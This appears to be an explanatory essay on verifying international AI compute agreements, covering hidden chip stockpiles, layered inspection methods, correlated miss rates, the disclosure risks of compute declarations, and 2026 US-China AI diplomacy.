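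MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it highly unlikely that everyone involved would keep it secret. That seems right for a frontier-scale model. But a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 500 sites if the network caused no slowdown, and that number will fall as algorithms improve.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a hypothetical deal with the United States, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be 20,000 to 280,000. A reader quotes this estimate in a comment under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and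 substantial uncertainty remains.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins, because the secret stock can't grow afterwards. But that stock can still become more dangerous if the computation needed for a given capability falls. If a state hides 20,000 H100-equivalents and 5% fail each year, about 17,000 will still work after three years. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, those 17,000 will be able to do what would take about 460,000 today.

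## Combining the checks, and what they disclose

Inspectors can miss hidden chips, and they can miss forbidden work at a known site. The main proposals therefore combine several partial checks, so that one might catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons, and on how much a state will let its rivals see.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and four colleagues give a detailed version in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review. They started from the IAEA's division between correctness and completeness and turned it into four questions:

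1. Did the chips do the work that their owner declared?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do something else?
4. Are there other chips that nobody declared?

A "layer" is a set of similar methods that can answer all four. The paper describes six:

| Layer | How it tests a declaration | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of each job | Tamper-resistant designs that chipmakers adopt |
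| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The taps, and software that recognises undeclared work |
| Analog sensors | Inspectors compare power use and other physical signs with the declared jobs | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and good estimates for each job |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Safe channels and rewards |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Agreed limits on the questions |
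| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Little that the largest states lack |

Accountancy falls under the third question, where inspectors compare a site's estimated total computation with its declared jobs. The estimate has an error margin, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends the external devices mainly for agreements that can tolerate a little undeclared computing.

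Records signed by the chip could leave a smaller margin, but they are harder to trust because the same chip does the work and produces the record of it. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on one of the main alternatives, which uses network taps and tamper-resistant enclosures.

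The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100-equivalents running for three months perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Adding layers may not help detect smaller runs, which can fall within the error margins of several layers at once.

### Gathering chips into monitored buildings

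Scher and colleagues would simplify the problem by requiring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, but smaller owners might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

Each state would have 120 days to gather its clusters and file a register of them, listing the chips' location, type, number, network connections and any serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Nobody could move chips without 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

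This register serves as a form of accountancy. Because every transfer needs approval, it is close to a running balance of chips, but it doesn't record what the chips compute. On-site inspectors would have to check that separately, at least until chips with reliable built-in monitoring exist.

The plan needs less new technology than the RAND layers, but it can't work until states have found their existing chips. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse, and because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also admit that a government could sabotage its own search, and would guard against this with intelligence and challenge inspections, which one state can request at a suspicious site in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes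 that none has ever taken place.

### Three checks and one false inventory

Suppose that inspectors meter a data center's power, tap its network and classify its workloads, and that each check misses 30% of violations. If the checks are independent, the chance that a violation escapes all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027,

or 2.7%.

Now suppose that all three checks depend on the owner's list of chips. Inspectors use the list to decide how much power to expect, where to attach the taps and which chips to classify. If the owner leaves 1,000 chips off the list and runs them in a separately powered room, none of the three checks examines them. All three fail together unless someone notices that the list is false. If inspectors fail to notice 30% of the time, the three checks combined also miss the chips about 30% of the time.

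Real checks would probably fall somewhere in between. If they succeed or fail together in a share s of cases and act independently in the rest, three checks miss

0.3 × s + 0.027 × (1 − s).

| Share of cases in which the checks succeed or fail together | Missed by three checks | Missed by six checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 16% | 15% |
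| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The 30% is an illustration, not a measured rate. But even with a small overlap, extra checks soon add little. With a 10% overlap, doubling the checks to six reduces the miss rate to 3.1%, while removing the overlap from the original three would reduce it to 2.7%. An agreement may therefore gain more from a second source for the inventory, such as the packaging plants' records, than from more sensors.

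*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its six layers "largely independent". That seems fair for a chip's signed records and a conversation with a technician, but less so for some other pairs. For example, chips that block forbidden work would help against hidden clusters only after states had found the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. The paper acknowledges that this method is only partly redundant.

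A government could also defeat all three layers that depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spying) by using only a small, carefully vetted and closely watched team. Large teams are harder to control, and the published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But a secret project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Layers can also strengthen each other. A government that wants to tamper with thousands of chips has to involve engineers, and one of them may reveal the tampering.

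Even fully independent checks help only against the violations they are designed to detect. If the checks at known sites miss 2.7% of violations and the search for hidden sites misses 30%, a careful cheat will build a hidden site. The whole system then misses about 30% of violations, however good the checks at known sites are.

The 2.7% figure also depends on inspectors treating any single alarm as a detection. If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at a compliant site, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three will do so. Inspectors could wait for alarms from two checks, which would cut the false alarm rate to 0.7% but raise the share of missed violations to 22%.

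Inspectors can respond to a single alarm without accusing anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site more closely, then request more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could demand that the owner switch the chips off. Pausing 100,000 H100-equivalents for a week would cost about $34 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so owners would resist a pause based on weak evidence.

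### What a compute declaration reveals

Inspectors with more intrusive access also learn more about things unrelated to compliance. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this helps explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The conflict is sharpest where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building.

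Satellites can recognise missile silos, which are large and fixed. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks inside may learn trade secrets unrelated to any weapon. Daley places AI data centers between silos and fermenters because they are visible from outside, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists, spies and soldiers.

A nuclear power station's fuel inventory gives away much less:

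| What a rival could learn about | From a power station's fuel inventory | From a data center's compute declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | How much fuel the station holds and when it refuels | How large a model the state could train, how soon, and what limits it |
| Customers | Almost nothing, since the station supplies the grid | Which companies and agencies rent chips, and how many |
| Targets | The location of a plant that is usually public | Which buildings matter most to AI work, perhaps including military work |

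A rival can learn a lot from simple totals. Suppose monthly declarations show one customer's chips at a site rising from 20,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents for April and May, then falling back. The rival could work out that the customer had performed up to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and might guess that a new model was coming.

A list of who owns which chips is less sensitive than a record of how the chips were used, which may include weights and algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that an enemy could still use the ownership list to choose military targets, but suggests that deterrence and physical protection would reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips together, because this makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. A government that fears a surprise attack may see that as a reason not to sign.

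Their agreement would also reveal much more about the work. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The inspectors couldn't take any data away, but they could remember useful ideas they saw there. The RAND paper's methods would show inspectors less, but many still need years of development. The choice is therefore partly between a system that could start soon and one that discloses little enough for rivals to tolerate.

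Inspectors' own files are also a target. In a confidential 2025 report, which Bloomberg obtained, the IAEA complained that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran called the agency's language defamatory. Iran has also alleged that information from the agency reached Israel and led to the assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists. Whether or not that is true, a government deciding what to declare about its AI programme will remember the allegation.

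### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Cryptography can reduce how much inspectors have to see. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance by computing on private data and revealing only the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes running tests on sealed computers and outputting only "pass" or "fail". Rivals may not trust each other's chips to run such tests. *If you can't trust then verify* describes Cankaya's "Glass Perimeter", in which the two sides' equipment exchanges signals only as light, so their electronics never touch.

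These methods protect large secrets better than small ones. Thirty thousand pass-or-fail answers come to less than 4 kilobytes, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, so nobody could steal the model this way. But a single bit can reveal whether a cluster was busy on a particular day. Daley warns that a series of such reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again with better AI in a few years.

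Daley also argues that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder. A government that fears spying restricts the data it shares. The gaps raise doubts about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the other country use to demand more access. More access then increases the fear of spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes the same trade-off for small satellites and AI.

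No instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but their data didn't show that seven visits were enough or that three were too few. The treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

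That history supports only part of the argument. The two governments were haggling over inspections because their instruments were too weak, and with better seismometers they could have learned more about tests without sending anyone into a secret building. Better monitoring is most likely to backfire when it reveals more about other activities than about violations, as power readings and job records easily could.

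Daley would require "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown this works for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also wants the parties to test ways of cheating before they take firm positions. They could then agree on a detection rate in advance. If they settled on 90%, three checks like those in the example would suffice even with a 25% overlap, and opponents would find it harder to treat every remaining gap as proof of failure.

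### Safeguards or arms control

How much a disclosure could harm a state also depends on who receives the information, so the distinction Panda and McKeon draw between IAEA safeguards and arms control matters here. A non-nuclear-weapon state sends its safeguards declaration to the IAEA, while a state in an arms control treaty usually gives information to a rival and gets similar information back.

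AI proposals need both declarations to an international agency and verification by the governments themselves. Most countries have few advanced chips and could declare them to an agency. But the United States and China would mainly be the ones limiting each other's largest training runs, and neither is likely to rely on an agency's findings. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would collect the registers, while the two governments would carry out their own verification and could each veto the body's decisions.

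A state has less reason to fear that an outside agency will steal its secrets, but such an agency lacks the intelligence services of a major power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

The Additional Protocol is therefore a reasonable model for most countries but a poor one for the two that matter most. Drafters could borrow from the 1991 START treaty for those two. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared weapons in a classified agreement under that treaty, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

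Arms control also requires both sides to want the bargain. Daley thinks two rivals who expect to stay close might want advance warning of each other's training runs. A country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to give such warning. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, objects to treating AI like a weapon, because countries are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy. That competition is a good reason to expect countries to demand a lot in return for disclosure, since a list of a country's chips describes part of its economy as well as its military potential.

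### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have begun to discuss advanced AI but have not begun to declare their chips. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

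On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and as reported, neither it nor the dialogue obliges anyone to declare chips, data centers or training runs to another government.

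Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. They were asking for research and did not offer to file any declarations.

The expert proposals do include declarations. Scher and colleagues propose the most demanding version but concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. They would build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Daley describes a milder agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring, but could still carry them out. This resembles the Protocol's declarations of future plans, though states would have to give notice before the model was finished and copied.

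Governments could also sign an agreement without verification. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

Verification experts can start work before the politicians agree. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the system for verifying the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI can't wait that long and proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts. In a small first joint test, American and Chinese teams could look for deliberate errors in one data center's chip list. The organizers could count how often the checks missed the same error, and ask each team what else it had learned about the site.
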